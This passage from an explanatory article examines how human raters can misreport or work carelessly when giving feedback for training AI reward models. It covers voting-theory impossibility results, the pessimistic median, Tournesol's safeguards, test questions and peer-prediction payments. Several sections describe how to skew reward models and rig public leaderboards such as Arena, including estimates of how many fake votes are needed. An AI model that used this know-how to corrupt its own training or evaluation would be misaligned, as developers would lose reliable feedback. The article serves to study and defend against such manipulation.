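The two raters did not change their answers to any comparison involving B, and most raters still prefer A to B. The lie works because a loss to C, which nobody wants, counts against A.

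This lie would have failed under a Condorcet rule, which chooses the answer that beats each of the others in a direct majority vote, if there is one. A still beats both B and C by 3 to 2, so it would still win. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of machine learning and collective decisions, recommends such rules as less open to manipulation than counting wins. But voters can sometimes manipulate them by creating a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No answer then beats all the others, so another rule has to pick the winner.

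### Why a reward model resembles a count of wins

Counting pairwise wins in this way gives the same result as the Borda count, a voting rule that awards an option one point for every option ranked below it on each ballot. Developers who train a reward model on comparisons never choose this rule, but Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the Bradley–Terry model ranks options in the same order.

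Let p(a,b) be the share of raters who choose answer a over answer b, and suppose that raters compare every pair equally often. The Bradley–Terry loss is smallest when, for every answer a,

$$\sum_{b\neq a}\sigma(r_a-r_b)=\sum_{b\neq a}p(a,b)$$

The right side is a's actual share of wins, added up over all its opponents, and the left side is the total that the fitted scores predict. A higher score always means a higher predicted total, so an answer with more wins gets a higher score. If one answer loses every comparison, as C does when everyone is honest, its best-fitting score is infinitely low. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore add a small penalty for extreme scores, which doesn't change the order.

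In the example with misreporting, the fitted model scores B about 0.3 higher than A. It predicts that B would beat A 58 percent of the time, although B won only 40 percent of their direct comparisons. No set of three scores can match all three results, and the closest fit ranks B first.

The equivalence is exact only with unlimited data, evenly chosen pairs and a separate score for every answer. Real reward models estimate the scores of new answers from similar ones, and their training data cover few of the possible pairs. In a small simulation, Siththaranjan and colleagues found that the learned scores closely followed the Borda count. They did not test whether raters misreport in practice to exploit this. Their argument that raters have an incentive to misreport comes from voting theory, where this is a well-known weakness of the Borda count.

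Unlike one trained on comparisons, a reward model trained on ratings with squared error learns each answer's average rating. This average reflects how strongly raters feel, but raters can also shift it in their favor by exaggerating.

Raters can misreport without malice. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe an imaginary chatbot that helps students apply to college and learns from its users' comparisons. Most users come from wealthy families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American subsidy for low-income students. A poorer student who understood how the company pools comparisons would have a reason to vote for every answer that mentions the grant, even when another answer was better.

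### A model of strategic raters

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) analyses what happens when raters care about the language model that results from their feedback. Each of k raters compares n pairs of answers. A known list of d features, such as detail or warmth, describes every answer. Each rater has a weight for each feature and values an answer at the weighted sum of its features.

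An honest rater makes comparisons according to the Bradley–Terry model, using their true weights. A strategic rater invents a different set of weights and answers every comparison as if those were their true ones. The developer wants to maximise welfare, which is the value raters get from the finished model's answers, averaged over all raters. A training method is strategyproof if no rater can get a better result, on average, by inventing weights than by using their true ones.

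Raters in this model can exaggerate even though they only make comparisons, because the developer estimates each rater's weights from many choices. A rater who values A one point more than B can choose A in 99 percent of such pairs instead of 73 percent, which makes the gap look like 4.6 points.

One of their examples has two raters and two features, which could be accuracy and warmth. The first rater cares only about accuracy and the second only about warmth, each with a weight of 1. Answer A scores 0.5 on both features, while answer B scores 0.75 on accuracy and 0 on warmth. With honest reports, A is worth 0.5 to each rater, so its total of 1 beats B's 0.75. If the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like accuracy, A appears to be worth nothing to them. The apparent totals are then 0.5 for A and 0.75 for B, so the developer chooses B. The first rater gains 0.25 and the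 second loses 0.5.

The same lie can work against a method designed to protect the worst-off rater, because a rater can pretend that an answer would leave them with nothing.

### How one rater can ruin the result

Kleine Buening and colleagues also construct a case in which one strategic rater destroys almost all the welfare. The method in their case estimates each rater's weights separately, then looks for the model with the highest total value, making cautious assumptions where data are scarce.

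In an example of their construction with eleven raters, ten care only about the first of three features, each with a weight of 0.1. The eleventh cares only about the second, with a weight of 1. Answer A has 0.9999 points of the first feature and nothing else. Answer B has 0.01 points of the second feature and 0.99995 of the third, which nobody values. If everyone is honest, A is worth almost exactly 1 in total and B is worth 0.01.

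If the eleventh rater instead reports a weight of 1 for the third feature, B appears to be worth 0.99995, slightly more than A, so the developer chooses B. The group loses 99 percent of the possible welfare, while the rater who lied gains only 0.01. Changing the numbers can bring the loss arbitrarily close to 100 percent.

This worst case depends on letting one rater report a preference ten times as strong as anyone else's. If the developer scaled all raters' weights to the same overall size, the ten honest raters would easily outvote the eleventh. But scaling would erase real differences in how much people care, as it does when developers standardise the amounts that raters would pay for better answers.

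The example also doesn't directly apply to ordinary RLHF, in which developers usually pool everyone's comparisons and train a single reward model. One rater's influence then depends largely on how many of the comparisons they supply, but the pooled comparisons are still vulnerable to the kind of lie that let B beat A in the table above.

### The price of a strategyproof method

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any training method that gives raters no reason to lie will, in some cases, achieve at most 1/k of the best possible welfare, where k is the number of raters. That limit is 20 percent for five raters and 1 percent for a hundred.

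Their proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s. The theorem applies to elections in which voters rank the candidates and chance plays no role. If at least three candidates can win, the only strategyproof rules are dictatorships, in which one particular voter's favourite always wins.

Kleine Buening and colleagues turn any election into an RLHF problem with one prompt. Each candidate becomes a possible answer with its own feature, so raters can value the answers in any order. A rater's favourite answer is worth 1 to them, their second choice just under 1, and every other answer almost nothing. A strategyproof way to train the model would then also be a strategyproof way to hold the election. By the theorem, any such method must either follow one rater or have at most two answers that it can ever choose.

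Both possibilities can give very poor results. Suppose the method always picks the first rater's favourite, which is everyone else's last choice and has a total value of about 1. If the first rater's second choice is everyone else's favourite, it is worth about k in total, so the method achieves only about 1/k of the possible value. If the method can choose only two particular answers, all the raters might want a third and see almost no value in either of those two.

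The limit still applies when the procedure involves chance. Gibbard (1978), in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, proved that any such procedure that is strategyproof must be a random mixture of procedures that each either let only one participant influence the outcome or allow only two outcomes. The best-known example is random dictatorship, which picks a participant at random and follows that person's wishes. In the earlier example with five raters, A would have a 60 percent chance of winning and B a 40 percent chance, and no rater would have a reason to lie.

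Random dictatorship does badly when raters could compromise. Suppose every rater has a different favourite, which the others think worthless, but all share a second choice they like almost as much. The second choice is worth nearly k in total, while each favourite is worth about 1. A random dictator always picks a favourite, so the group again gets only about 1/k of the possible welfare. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) also uses random dictatorship as its main example of a strategyproof way to combine raters' preferences.

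The 1/k limit describes the worst case. If all raters agree, a random dictator makes the best possible choice. But a developer who knows nothing about the raters' preferences can't guarantee both honest feedback and good results.

### Why scores do not escape the limit

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is about rankings, but ratings can't avoid it, even though they contain more information. In *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, Gibbard (1973) proved a more general result that covers any procedure in which each participant chooses from a set of possible actions and those actions together determine the outcome. An action can be a ranking, a score from 1 to 5, a thumbs-up or a written comment.

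Vlek's lecture slides, *Allan Gibbard*, define the terms used in Gibbard's theorem. An action is dominant for a participant if no other action would lead to an outcome they like better, whatever everyone else does. A procedure is straightforward if every participant has a dominant action for every possible order of preference. A dictator is a participant who can bring about any possible outcome by choosing the right action. Gibbard's theorem states that every straightforward procedure has a dictator if chance plays no role and at least three outcomes are possible.

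For example, suppose a rater likes A best, then B, then C, and the developer chooses the answer with the most thumbs-up. If the other raters have given 10 thumbs-up to A, 10 to B and 5 to C, the rater should approve only A, because also approving B would leave the two tied. If the others have given 5 to A, 10 to B and 10 to C, A can't win, so the rater should approve B to keep C from winning. Whether to approve B depends on the other raters' votes, so neither approving it nor withholding approval is a dominant strategy.

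Medians also stop being strategyproof when the developer uses them to choose between answers. On a ten-point scale, suppose a rater's honest scores are 7 for A and 6 for B. A second rater gives A a 5 and B an 8, and a third gives both a 9. The medians are 7 for A and 8 for B, so B wins. If the first rater instead gives A a 10, A's median rises to 9 and A wins. This rater gains by exaggerating because they want A to win and don't mind if its score is too high, whereas the rater in the first example wanted the answer to get a particular score.

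Gibbard's theorem therefore implies that no feedback format can prevent misreporting in every case. A developer can still make misreporting harder or less rewarding, pay raters for honest effort, or find a setting where raters' preferences have a simpler structure than the theorem assumes.

### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues take the last of these routes by assuming that a language model can have more or less of each feature independently of the others. Under this assumption, a rater who wants more detail, for example, never has to give up warmth to get it.

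The developer then decides separately for each feature whether the model should have as much of it as possible or as little as possible. Because each decision has only two options, a majority vote is strategyproof. Taking the median of the raters' weights for each feature amounts to such a vote, since the median is positive when most raters want more of the feature and negative when most want less.

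Suppose three raters weight detail at 2, 0.5 and −1. Both the average and the median are 0.5, so the model should be more detailed. If the third rater reports −100, the average falls to −32.5 and the model becomes less detailed, but the median stays at 0.5.

Their algorithm, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, first uses each rater's comparisons to find that rater's maximum likelihood estimate (MLE), the set of weights under which the observed choices are most probable. It then finds other weights that are reasonably consistent with each rater's choices. For every combination of these weights, it takes the median for each feature. It scores each possible language model by the combination that makes that model look worst, then chooses the model with the best score.

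If raters could report their weights directly, the method would be completely strategyproof. With comparisons it is only approximately so, because errors in the estimated weights can push a median from positive to negative and give someone a reason to lie. A rater can gain at most about

$$\kappa\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

by misreporting, leaving out constants and logarithms. Here d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per rater. The factor κ is small if the rater's comparisons provide evidence about every language model that might result, and large if they leave out important features. Four times as many comparisons halve the possible gain.

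The shortfall from the best possible welfare is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}+\kappa^{*}k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where κ* measures how well the comparisons cover the best model. The first term shrinks as the number of raters k grows, but the second one grows. If the developer doubles the number of raters, each of them has to make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term the same. That is far from how companies collect feedback. The raters for Nvidia's HelpSteer3 collection made only about 20 to 30 judgments each on average.

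The first term also relies on the assumption that the median approaches the average as more raters take part. This is true if opinions are spread symmetrically, but not if they are skewed. Suppose 80% of raters slightly dislike detail, with a weight of −0.1, and the other 20% badly need it, with a weight of 1. The average is 0.12, so more detail would increase welfare, but the median is −0.1 however many raters there are. The median resists exaggeration because it ignores how strong preferences are, so it also ignores strong preferences that are real.

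The assumption that features are independent is also hard to satisfy. For example, a model can't be both as brief and as thorough as possible. When features conflict, raters have to accept less of one to get more of another, and they can again benefit from lying about what they would accept. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove their results but don't test them on real raters or language models, and their guarantee covers only values that are a weighted sum of known features.

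Even so, the analysis separates the effects of format and aggregation unusually clearly. Taking the median protects against misreporting, and comparisons weaken the guarantee because the developer has to infer the weights from noisy choices. To use the method, a developer has to record who made each judgment, since one can't take a median across raters after pooling their comparisons.

### Votes on public leaderboards

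Paid raters usually work under contract for a company that can check their work. Public leaderboards accept votes from almost anyone, and a high rank can bring a company publicity and customers. Several research groups have estimated how many dishonest votes would change the ranking on Arena, one such leaderboard, by running simulations on past votes rather than on the live site.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates that manipulating a leaderboard's rankings takes roughly a thousand votes if the site has no bot protection or other defences. Changes among the top five models took between 163 and 3,756 votes, depending on the model and how far it had to move. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) reports that hundreds of new votes could improve a model's rank in a data set of about 1.7 million votes.

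In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) used a smaller set of about 100,000 votes. Dishonest votes equal to less than 2 percent of the total were often enough to raise a model by two or three places, and 10 percent could raise some models by up to 20. The number of votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the data set, so a larger leaderboard is harder to manipulate, but not dramatically. Fleisig and colleagues trace the problem to the Borda count, which lets votes on other models change a model's position, as in the example with A, B and C.

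These figures partly reflect how close the models' scores are. When several models have nearly the same score, a small change can move one of them past all the others. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing 0.003 percent of the votes can change which models rank highest, even if nobody has cheated. A change in rank therefore doesn't always mean that users' overall opinion of a model has changed much.

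The simulations also assume that dishonest voters can often tell which model wrote an answer and that the site doesn't catch them. When the first of these studies appeared, in January 2025, Arena knew of no attempts to manipulate its ranking. It already limited each user's votes and looked for malicious users, and it was adding logins and more bot checks.

None of these studies tested a leaderboard based on ratings, so they don't show that comparisons are easier to manipulate than ratings. There is little reason to expect a large difference in simple cases, because one false vote in 10,000 changes a model's win rate by as much as one false thumbs-down in 10,000 changes its approval rate.

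Changing the aggregation rule can help without changing the votes. Fleisig and colleagues tested a version of the Bradley–Terry model that gives more weight to wins by highly ranked models. With this version, the most someone could raise a model by adding extra models to the leaderboard fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81. The new rule therefore mainly prevents extreme cases.

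The idea comes from real elections in two Pacific island states, Kiribati and Nauru, based on research that Fleisig and colleagues cite. Kiribati has used the Borda count. Nauru uses a variant that gives a voter's first choice 1 point, the second 1/2 and the third 1/3. Politicians and voters have tried the same tactics in both countries, but the tactics seem to have been far less effective in Nauru.

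### Tournesol

Tournesol is a website where volunteers judge which YouTube videos should be recommended more widely. Its founders expected people to try to manipulate it, because recommendations affect what millions of people see. The paper *Tournesol* (Hoang, Faucon and colleagues, 2021) describes the site's first design.

They chose comparisons over ratings because they worried that contributors would abuse the ends of a rating scale, and that videos with strict reviewers would score lower than equally good videos with lenient ones.

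However, Tournesol's comparisons also record strength. Contributors see two videos and set a slider between 0 (the left one is far better) and 100 (the right one is far better). This brings back both problems in a milder form. In the early data, one contributor kept the slider near the middle, while another who had judged similar videos often moved it close to the ends.

The website therefore relies on its aggregation rule for protection. It first works out a score θ for each video from each contributor's comparisons, then looks for a global score ρ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

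$$\sum_{n} w_n\,|\theta_n-\rho|+\nu\rho^2$$

The first part measures how far the global score is from each contributor's score, and by itself it would give a weighted median. A contributor pulls on the global score with the same strength whether their own score is slightly higher or far higher, so exaggerating doesn't help them. The second part keeps the global score near zero until enough contributors agree. With the original setting of ν = 1, one contributor alone could move a video's global score from 0 to at most 0.5.

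The weight w limits the influence of very active contributors. It reaches 0.5 after someone has compared a video three times and 0.75 after nine, but it never exceeds 1. Without this limit, a few enthusiasts could dominate the scores, since they supplied most of the early comparisons.

The rule draws on a method that has a strategyproofness theorem, but Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't quite apply to Tournesol. The main reason is that each Tournesol question concerns two videos at once, while the theorem requires a separate question about each. Comparisons make honesty harder to guarantee here, as they do for the pessimistic median.

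A median does not protect against someone who opens enough fake accounts to form a majority. Tournesol initially gave full influence only to people with an email address from a trusted organisation, such as a university, where it is hard to create many accounts. That excluded most potential contributors. Since September 2023, it has used a more flexible system in which trusted users can vouch for others, and the algorithm limits how much trust any one person can pass on. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) describes this system in detail.

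Tournesol gives accounts without enough trust some influence, but for each video it caps their total extra voting weight at 2 units plus a tenth of the trusted users' total weight. If the trusted users' weight adds up to 30, less trusted accounts can together receive at most 5 extra units, however many there are. One fully trusted user can change a video's final score by at most about 10 points on a scale from −100 to 100.

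In simulations of the new system, making these limits stricter improved the scores when many users were untrustworthy but made them less accurate when most could be trusted. *Robust Sparse Voting* (2022), which developed one of the system's main components, found the same trade-off when voters gave scores directly. A strict limit reduced accuracy only slightly when no voters were malicious, and without it the method did poorly when some were. The limits therefore protect against malicious voters whether people give scores or comparisons.

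By September 2024, more than 10,000 people had made over 190,000 comparisons of about 35,000 videos on Tournesol. Hoang and colleagues report no real attack on the site, so the only evidence of how well its defences work comes from the simulations. People made about 19 comparisons each on average, which gives Tournesol little evidence about most contributors. It therefore relies on up to 100 of its most active trusted users to put everyone's scores on a common scale.

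## Careless raters and raters who game their pay

Many paid raters have no stake in the result and want to collect their money for as little work as possible. Unlike raters who want to steer a model, they may not read its answers. Psychologists call this behavior careless responding when it happens in questionnaires, and it doesn't always look random. *When Respondents Don't Care Anymore* (2023) describes respondents who enter a repeating pattern such as 1-2-3-4-5, and others who start carefully and stop paying attention partway through.

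A careless rater comparing two answers can click at random, always choose the first answer or always choose the longer one. With ratings, the rater can give random scores or give every answer the most common score. In both formats, a rater can also copy a chatbot's verdict.

Always choosing the longer answer does more damage than choosing at random or giving everything the same rating, because it can reverse which answer ranks higher. Suppose 75 percent of careful raters prefer answer A to answer B. If a fifth of all comparisons are coin flips, A's share falls to 70 percent and the estimated score gap shrinks from 1.1 to 0.85, but A stays ahead. If a fifth of raters give everything a 5, the gaps between average ratings shrink by a fifth and the order again stays the same. But if a fifth of raters always choose the longer answer, a short answer that 60 percent of careful raters prefer wins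 only 48 percent of its comparisons against a longer one.

### How often paid participants cut corners

The most detailed recent figures come from surveys, not from RLHF. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, paid 250 people to answer questions about drones in July and August 2025. They flagged participants who repeatedly moved text between the survey and another program, or who admitted using a chatbot. They flagged 8 percent of those who took the basic survey on Prolific, a recruitment site popular with academics, and 83.7 percent on Amazon Mechanical Turk. About 41 percent of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together. The groups had only about 50 people each, and copying and pasting does not prove chatbot use, but the gap between the two sites is far too large to be chance. All participants had approval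 rates above 98 percent for their earlier jobs, so a good record is little protection.

A chatbot saves the most effort on a survey's written answers, while a comparison needs only a click. The flagged participants may have clicked carelessly as well. Only 67.4 percent of them correctly answered a simple multiple-choice question about the text, compared with 90.9 percent of the others. Every chatbot that Xu and Malkin tried got the question right, so they suspect that the flagged participants used a chatbot for the writing and clicked through the rest. A developer who asks raters to justify their choices could similarly receive a polished paragraph attached to a random click.

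When Xu and Malkin blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, estimated chatbot use fell to at least 27.5 percent, but 29.4 percent of the responses were now useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question. A minimum working time would not have helped either, because the flagged participants took longer than the others, with a median of 607 seconds against 372.

Companies that sell training data have had similar trouble. According to internal documents that the magazine Inc. obtained and Futurism reported on, contractors on a Scale AI project to train Google's models submitted gibberish, false information and text from GPT models between March 2023 and April 2024, and many still got paid. Scale AI disputed the story. In a statement quoted in ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025), the company said it had safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers.

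### Ten test questions

Developers can mix test questions, items whose right answer they already know, into a rater's ordinary work. Suppose a rater has to get at least eight out of ten right. Someone who is right with probability p on each question passes with probability

$$P(\text{pass})=45\,p^8(1-p)^2+10\,p^9(1-p)+p^{10}$$

For ratings on a seven-point scale, suppose a score counts as right if it is within one point of the experts' score.

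| Rater | Right on each question | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing, clicks at random | 50% | 5.5% |
| Comparing, always chooses the longer answer | 65% | 26% |
| Comparing, careful | 90% | 93% |
| Rating, scores at random | 43% | 2.0% |
| Rating, always gives a 5 | 80% | 68% |
| Rating, careful | 90% | 93% |

The random scorer is right 43 percent of the time because three of the seven scores are acceptable whenever the experts' score is between 2 and 6. The success rates of the other two shortcuts depend on the test material, and the table assumes that the longer answer is better in 65 percent of test pairs and that experts give 80 percent of answers a 4, 5 or 6. Under these assumptions, random raters are slightly easier to catch with ratings than with comparisons, but a rater who always gives the usual score will probably pass.

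The developer can prevent this by balancing the test questions. If only four of the ten test answers deserve a 4, 5 or 6, the rater who always gives a 5 gets only four right and fails. In comparisons, the shorter answer should be right in half of the test pairs, and the better answer should come first in half of them. However, if most ordinary answers are decent, balancing the ratings means including a series of terrible ones, which lets raters recognize that they are being tested.

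Test questions that ask for ratings also penalise some careful people. A strict rater who scores everything two points below the experts fails almost every question unless the developer first corrects for that strictness. The same rater could still pass a test made of comparisons.

Raters who are careless only some of the time are harder to catch in either format. Someone who clicks at random on half the pairs and is right 90 percent of the time on the rest is right 70 percent of the time overall, and passes 38 percent of the time. With twenty questions and a pass mark of 16, this rater's chance of passing falls to 24 percent, while the chance for someone who always clicks at random falls to 0.6 percent.

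Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that good test questions have a clear answer and look like the ordinary work. To find candidates, they picked the pairs on which an existing reward model was most confident. They asked 90 Prolific workers to choose the safer answer in nine pairs, with a bonus for getting the two test questions right. Half the workers got realistic test questions, and the other half got the same pairs with an added instruction such as "select Response 2".

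Workers who passed the realistic test were right on 92.2 percent of the other seven pairs, and those who failed were right on 81.1 percent. With the explicit instruction, the figures were 90.3 and 83.3 percent. Realistic questions seem to separate good raters from bad ones somewhat better, though 45 people per group is too few to be sure. Even those who failed did much better than the 50 percent expected from random clicking, so a developer who discards all their work loses many correct judgments.

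A bonus for passing also gives raters a reason to do just enough to pass. With ten questions, slipping from 90 to 85 percent accuracy lowers a rater's chance of the bonus from 93 to 82 percent. With a hundred questions and a pass mark of 80, the same slip lowers it only from 99.9 to about 93 percent. Liu and colleagues prove that, because raters adjust their effort, extra test questions improve a pass-or-fail bonus much more slowly than one would expect from ordinary statistics. Paying in proportion to the number of right answers gets closer to the ideal result as questions are added, since there is no pass mark to aim for.

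### Repeated pairs, circular preferences and flat scores

Many pairs of answers have no clear winner, so a developer cannot use them as test questions for raters. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that an expert's opinion helps little with such pairs. If 60 percent of careful raters and 60 percent of experts prefer answer A, a careful rater agrees with an expert 52 percent of the time, while a random clicker agrees 50 percent of the time. In three of the paper's four data sets, telling a careful rater from one who sometimes clicks at random would take at least 100 to 500 expert-checked comparisons. A company that can afford that many expert judgments might as well have the experts do the rating.

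They suggest giving the rater the same pair twice. If the rater reads a share η of the pairs carefully and clicks at random on the rest, the chance of making the same choice both times is

$$P(\text{same choice})=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\eta\,(1-\delta)}{2}$$

where δ allows for careful raters who change their minds. If δ is 0.2, a rater who reads everything agrees with themselves 90 percent of the time, and one who reads nothing does so 50 percent of the time. The check works even when careful people disagree with one another.

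The formula assumes that careless raters click at random. Someone who always chooses the first answer would look perfectly consistent, so the developer should swap the two answers when showing a pair the second time. That rater then contradicts themselves on every repeated pair. Swapping does not catch a rater who always chooses the longer answer.

The check also requires a lot of work from each rater. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8 percent of items, with at least 20 other items in between, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats per rater, so each rater would have to judge roughly 200 to 400 items. At the recommended rate, the average HelpSteer3 rater would have repeated only one or two pairs.

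Comparisons allow another check, which needs no known answers, because one rater's choices can form a cycle just as majority votes can. Two of the eight possible results from comparing three answers in pairs are cycles, so a rater who clicks at random produces one a quarter of the time. The chance that such a rater gets through ten sets of three without a cycle is only 5.6 percent, about the same as the chance of passing the ten test questions. Careful raters will also produce some cycles when the answers are close. Rating scales cannot produce cycles, because even random scores put the answers in a consistent order.

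Ratings contain other signs of carelessness. A rater who gives a 5 to twenty answers in a row stands out, and so does one who uses all seven scores equally often when most people rarely give a 1. *Careless responding detection revisited* compares 14 statistics of this kind, such as the variability of a person's responses, with direct checks such as absurd statements. In comparisons with shuffled positions, choosing the first answer twenty times in a row also stands out, since the chance of that is about one in a million. But a random clicker chooses the first answer about half the time, as a careful rater does.

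A rater can avoid a flat pattern by alternating between 4, 5 and 6. Those scores will be close to most experts' scores, but they won't rise and fall with the quality of the answers. The developer can detect this by comparing them with other raters' scores, if it corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

### Careless raters and raters with no opinion

A rater who gives two different verdicts on the same answers may not have read them, or may have read them carefully and had no preference. Removing the rater makes sense in the first case, but in the second the developer should remove or rewrite the question. Ghafouri and colleagues also distinguish opinions that people make up on the spot, which can change with the wording of a question, from genuine but unsettled ones.

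Researchers examined 44 cases from PRISM, a data set of people's scores for chatbot answers, in which the same person had scored an identical answer to an identical prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They attributed 25 to the rater having no opinion, 14 to opinions made up on the spot, four to failures of the rating process and one to a genuine but unsettled opinion. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 47 and then 1 to a reply that just repeated the user's prompt, probably because they had not read it properly the first time.

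This classification relies mostly on the raters' answers, and nobody can tell from those whether a rater was paying attention. A person who scores the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 may have no opinion about greetings or may be moving the slider at random. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and depend on the wording and type of content.

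Ghafouri and colleagues' second data set gives better evidence for this. It comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 Prolific workers rated the same 150 prompts for harm from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that asked for the same thing in different words. Five percent of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart for a pair about the bank Goldman Sachs, compared with 22 and 24 percent for pairs about computer security and a nuclear reactor. Two random scores on this scale differ by more than 30 points about half the time. The 5 percent therefore suggests that at most a tenth of these people were scoring at random, which would explain only about five of the 22 to 24 percentage points. Most of the remaining inconsistency seems to come from people who reacted to the wording or were unsure.

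The paper claims that removing inconsistent raters changed the majority harm label for 18.6 percent of prompts, but its appendix gives a lower number. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and called the prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Using only the more consistent half of the raters changed the label for 17 of 150 prompts, or 11.3 percent. Using only the less consistent half changed it for 11. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7 percent of 150, which is probably where the published figure comes from. Some of the 17 changes may also be due to chance, since drawing five different raters can change the result of a close vote. The appendix does not report how many labels change when a random half of the raters is removed.

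"Inconsistent" here describes a rater whose scores vary a lot among prompts on one theme, such as privacy, relative to how much that rater's scores vary in general. But prompts on the same theme can differ in how harmful they are, and a careful rater should score them differently. The less consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13.2 points lower on average, so removing them would make the labels stricter but would not necessarily remove the people who weren't paying attention.

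### Paying for agreement

A developer can also pay raters more when they agree with each other, so that careless work earns less. The simplest version pays for every match, but it discourages honest ratings. If a rater thinks an answer is bad but expects 60 percent of colleagues to give it a thumbs-up, a thumbs-up is more likely to earn the payment. Raters would also match every time if they all approved everything.

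Peer prediction is a family of payment rules designed to reward honest ratings when nobody knows the true answer. Dasgupta and Ghosh introduced one in 2013 that pays a rater for matching a colleague on the same item and charges them for matching on unrelated items, which rewards only agreement beyond chance. Suppose two honest raters each approve 80 percent of answers and agree on 85 percent of the answers they both rate. They would match on unrelated answers 68 percent of the time by chance, so they are rewarded for the 17-point difference. Two raters who approve everything always match, on the same answer or on unrelated ones, so they earn nothing.

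That rule assumes that tasks are interchangeable and unrelated, but comparisons of answers to the same prompt are related. If A beats B and B beats C, then A will probably beat C. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) bases a payment rule for comparisons on this connection.

Take three answers, A, B and C. Rater 1 compares A with B, rater 2 compares C with B, and rater 3 compares C with A. Each report s is +1 if the rater prefers the first answer named and −1 if not. Rater 1 receives

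$$s_1s_2-s_1s_3$$

If rater 1 says that A beats B, they get a bonus when rater 2 says that C beats B and a penalty when rater 3 says that C beats A. The payment is 2, 0 or −2, and the developer can add a fixed amount so that nobody owes money.

To see why rater 1 earns more by reporting honestly, suppose that the other two raters always report correctly and that all orders of the three answers are equally likely at first. Once rater 1 finds A better than B, three orders remain possible.

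| Order, best first | Rater 2 (C or B) | Rater 3 (C or A) | Pay for reporting A | Pay for reporting B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | B | A | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, B | C | A | 2 | −2 |
| C, A, B | C | C | 0 | 0 |

An honest report earns 2/3 on average, a false one loses 2/3, and a random click earns zero. These amounts shrink when raters make mistakes, but it remains true that if A seems better than B, a third answer is more likely to beat B than to beat A. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that no rater gains by deviating while the others are honest. The proof assumes that raters have similar tastes and that preferences are stronger between answers further apart in the ranking. For example, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C more often than A beats B or B beats C.

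Chen and colleagues tested the rule on rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 249 people, averaging 100 payments for each person. More than 75 percent of people earned a positive amount with their real preferences, compared with about half when everyone's choices were random. The rule therefore rewards honesty on average, but it is a poor test of any one person because many people who click at random also earn a positive amount. The researchers also chose a fairly similar group of people to fit their assumptions. On a divisive political question, a rater whose two colleagues hold the opposite view may earn more by lying.

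The model leaves out the effort that rating takes. In practice, an honest report has to pay enough more than a random click to make reading worthwhile. Raters may also accept lower pay if they have their own reasons for wanting to change the AI model being trained.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, propose a simpler rule for raters who rank several answers. It pays each rater for the share of pairs that they put in the same order as one colleague. Paying for simple agreement fails for thumbs-up ratings, but it works for rankings because neither order of two answers is more likely before anyone reads them. Under standard models of noisy ranking, a colleague is more likely to share a rater's honest opinion about a pair than to contradict it. The rule also allows some raters to be less accurate than others. It needs two raters to judge the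 same pairs, whereas the 2024 scheme lets each rater judge a single pair that nobody else sees.

Under the 2024 scheme, if everyone clicks at random or always reports +1, the average payment is zero because the bonus and the penalty cancel out. If everyone reports the opposite of what they think, they earn as much as honest raters, because reversing all three reports leaves the payment unchanged. They therefore gain nothing by colluding this way, and a few test questions would expose it. Chen, Feng and Yu do not rule out more profitable collusion in which raters play different roles, but they consider it unlikely because it would take complex coordination.

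Raters can use the same shortcut without agreeing on it beforehand. If they all choose the longer answer, their choices always fit into one ranking by length, so they earn the full 2/3 on average, more than honest raters who sometimes make mistakes. The 2024 proof doesn't cover this case because it applies only when a rater's report depends solely on their opinion of the pair. Similarly, the 2026 rule's guarantee that honesty pays best holds only if raters can't coordinate on an outside ordering of the answers, such as length. Raters who all consult the same chatbot would also agree and collect the reward. Test questions in which the shorter answer is right would expose raters who choose by length, but not those who consult a good chatbot, which would answer correctly.
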